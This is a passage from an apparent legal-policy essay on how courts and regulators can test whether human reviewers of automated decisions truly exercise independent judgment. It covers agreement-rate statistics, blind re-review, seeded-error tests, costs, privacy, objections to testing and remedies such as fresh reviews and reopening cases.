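Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 95 percent of cases, and a reviewer working alone is right in 90 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 85.5 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.90) and both are wrong in 0.5 percent (0.05 × 0.10), so they agree in 86 percent. Over 1,000 cases, they would agree about 860 times, and chance would rarely add or subtract more than 30. If the office's records show 990 agreements, something other than chance must explain the difference.

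Deference is one possible explanation. A reviewer who adopted the program's answer without thinking in 93 percent of cases, and judged the rest herself, would agree with it about 99 percent of the time.

But easy cases could produce the same figure. Suppose 970 of the files are so clear that the program and the reviewer always get them right, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right on the other 30. They would agree on about 20 of the hard files, bringing the total to about 990 agreements. The program would then be right in 99.4 percent of all cases, so the office can't rely on this explanation if its own audits show that 5 percent of outputs are wrong.

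Shared evidence could also raise the rate of agreement, because a misleading record can lead the program and the reviewer to the same mistake. But the difference in their accuracy limits how often they can agree. If the program is right in 95 percent of cases and the reviewer in only 90 percent, she makes at least 50 mistakes per 1,000 cases that the program doesn't, so they can't agree more than 95 percent of the time. For them to agree 99 percent of the time, her accuracy would have to be within one percentage point of the program's.

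Comparing overrides with the program's errors is more useful, as in the example of the Austrian job-seeker score. If the program is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer overrides it in ten, at least 40 errors remain, whether she was under orders, was careless or had misleading records.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. Wagner similarly thinks a reviewer who very rarely disagrees probably lacks real authority. Both claims are too strong. A conscientious reviewer will rarely disagree with a program that is right 99.4 percent of the time, and she can't correct errors that the file doesn't reveal.

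If an organisation says it has never measured the program's error rate, a court could check the program's plans for assumptions about how well human reviewers would perform. US railway rules require companies to document such assumptions so that they can be compared with actual results, as Crootof and colleagues note. If the organisation expected reviewers to catch 80 percent of errors and they caught at most 20 percent, it would be hard to argue that the review was working as intended.

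### Deciding the same files again

In a blind re-review, a second person decides a random sample of the files without seeing the program's output or the first reviewer's conclusion. Suppose a court's expert samples 200 refusals that an office's reviewers upheld, and the second reviewers would have paid 40 of those claims. Allowing for chance, the second reviewers would probably have paid between 15 and 26 percent of all the claims whose refusals the office upheld.

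Disagreement between the second reviewers and the first doesn't by itself show that the first reviewers deferred, since reasonable people can disagree about a file. Two people should re-review each file separately. Suppose they disagree with the first reviewers about 20 percent of the files. If they disagree with each other about 18 percent, the 20 percent figure means little. If they disagree with each other about only 4 percent, it is strong evidence that something other than the merits influenced the original reviews. The second reviewers must also be free of the office's instructions and targets, or they may just repeat its mistakes.

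It is important to sample cases where the reviewer agreed with the program, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing them for rubber-stamping. Like Agudo and colleagues, it also recommends that reviewers judge a case before they see the program's recommendation. If the software saves that first judgment, the office has a permanent record of the program's influence. In the earlier example, a reviewer's first judgment might differ from the program's answer in 140 of 1,000 files, and her final decision in only ten. The office would then have to explain why she changed her mind 130 times.

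### Planting errors

A seeded-error test measures whether a reviewer notices when the program is wrong. Suppose an office places 100 files with wrong outputs among each reviewer's ordinary work. One reviewer catches 90 and another catches five. If the program is usually right, both might have agreed with it in 99 percent of their ordinary files, so comparing their agreement rates would not show this difference. Chance might change each result by several points, but it can't explain a gap of 85.

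The office should also count how many correct outputs each reviewer overturned, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 100 errors.

The reviewer who caught five isn't providing an effective check, but the result doesn't show why. To find out, the office could give her similar files with no output attached. If she decides 90 of 100 correctly, she can do the work, and either the output or pressure to follow it is stopping her. Repeating the test after her manager has withdrawn his instructions would help show whether she follows the output because of pressure or habit.

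The choice of errors matters too. In the hardship-payment office, half of the planted files might misstate a balance of €740 as €74,000, and the other half might count money the claimant was holding for a relative. An officer who followed the manager's instruction would catch most of the first kind and almost none of the second. Her overall score of about 50 percent would not show how closely her pattern of catches and misses fit the instruction.

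No court or regulator appears to have ordered a blind re-review or a seeded-error test in a dispute of this kind. The ICO's *Human review* guidance comes closest. It suggests that organisations consider "mystery shopping exercises", which use deliberately misleading information, to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful. It does expect organisations to log overrides with reasons, give reviewers manageable caseloads and ensure that reviewers are independent. There is some need for testing, because a draft ICO impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

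Tests of people working with machines are already routine in other fields. US regulations require makers of certain medical devices to test whether the intended users can use them effectively, according to Crootof and colleagues.

An accidental fault can test reviewers in the same way as deliberately planted errors. A fault at the Allegheny County hotline produced wrong risk scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones they had seen. An organisation that discovers such a fault can recalculate the outputs and count how many errors its reviewers caught. This involves no deception, and it measures what reviewers did before a lawsuit gave them a reason to be careful.

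### Cost, privacy and control

If two people each re-reviewed 200 files blind, at 12 minutes per file, the work would take 80 hours in total. That is a small expense in a class action against an insurer but far out of proportion to a dispute over one hardship payment. An individual claimant should usually ask for a fresh decision instead, or rely on a test that a regulator has already carried out.

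A seeded-error test needs more files, because reviewers may notice if errors suddenly become common. If the office plants one error in every 100 files, it needs 10,000 files for 100 errors. Twenty officers who each review 25 files a day would finish in four weeks. The 100 errors would be enough to assess the office, but each officer would see only about five, which is too few to judge that officer.

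The office would have to use invented claimants or altered copies of closed files, and make sure that no real person lost a payment because of the test. Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not when. The office should not discipline individual officers for missing planted errors, particularly if the test is meant to find out whether their manager is the problem.

Re-review raises a harder privacy problem because it uses real files. Removing names is easy, but the bank statements have to stay because the reviewer needs them as evidence. The court could limit access to a few people under a duty of confidentiality and publish only totals.

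Neither side should run the tests alone. The organisation could plant only obvious errors or warn its staff, and the claimant's lawyers could plant errors that nobody could find. It would be better for a neutral expert to run them, after both sides agree on which outputs are wrong. For a blind re-review, the expert should choose the sample from the period before the lawsuit. A seeded-error test only measures how reviewers behave now, so a good result doesn't prove that they behaved the same way when they refused the claimant.

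### Objections to testing

One danger is that managers will tell staff to produce overrides. Suppose a court required reviewers to override 5 percent of outputs, and an officer met the quota by changing 50 of 1,000 results at random. If the program had made 50 mistakes, she would correct two or three and spoil about 47 correct results, nearly doubling the number of errors. A court should never set a target for overrides. Blind re-review and seeded errors are harder to game because the officer doesn't know which files the expert will check.

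To run the tests, an expert needs the files, the outputs and the reviewers' decisions. Companies may object that this would expose trade secrets, but the expert doesn't need the source code, which the court let UnitedHealth withhold.

Forecasts are a bigger obstacle to testing independence than secrecy is, because nobody can say for certain that a prediction of 20 days in a nursing facility is wrong for a particular patient. The expert could instead plant errors in the facts behind the prediction, such as another patient's diagnosis, and see whether reviewers noticed. That would show whether they checked the facts, but not whether they felt free to disagree with a forecast based on correct ones.

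An organisation may also argue that its reviewers deferred but still reached the right result. This is often true, and blind re-review could help prove it. If independent reviewers uphold 97 of every 100 refusals, few people lost money because of the deference. But if a contract promised independent judgment, the organisation still broke that promise, and the accuracy of its decisions should affect only what it owes.

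A court can also learn little from these tests about whether human review serves purposes other than accuracy. An officer could catch 90 of 100 planted errors without giving anyone a fair hearing. Crootof and colleagues think it may be nearly impossible to verify that a human is protecting something as vague as fundamental rights.

### Remedies

The usual remedy for one person is a fresh review, which can cure the defect in the decision. But the court should first order the office to withdraw the instruction, or the second officer will be subject to it too. The office should also pay any money it owes for the period before the new decision.

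The judge in the New York detention case recognised that a fresh review can't undo the harm of waiting for it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* also objects that getting one can be slow.

If the defect affected many people, the court has to decide whose cases to reopen. A blind re-review of a sample can guide that choice. If 20 percent of the sample should have gone the other way, the organisation should reopen all the refusals. If the figure is 1 percent, it may be enough to notify everyone and review the cases of those who ask. Cost alone is a weak excuse for not reopening cases, since Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined more than 60,000 fraud findings.

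Court orders about future decisions should require results as well as procedures. In New York, training and written assessments had little visible effect on release rates. A court could require the organisation to repeat the seeded-error test every six months and report the results. Where a tool makes reviewers explain only their disagreements, the court could also require them to document their reasons for agreeing, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends.

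Wagner proposes applying the rules on fully automated decisions to quasi-automated ones when the organisation can't or won't provide a real review. Under the GDPR, the people affected could then demand an explanation, and the organisation would need a legal basis for automating the decision.

A court could also order the organisation to stop describing the process as human review. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) uses the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for a system that seems to involve human judgment but doesn't. One of its examples is a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who listens to a complaint but has no authority to make an exception. The paper argues that such a system misleads people about their chance of changing the result, and makes it harder for the public to debate whether to automate the decision at all.

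With accurate labelling, the man with the funeral money would at least know that pleading with the officer is useless. But if the law entitled him to human review, labelling would be an inadequate remedy, because the office would be admitting the breach while still not giving him that review.
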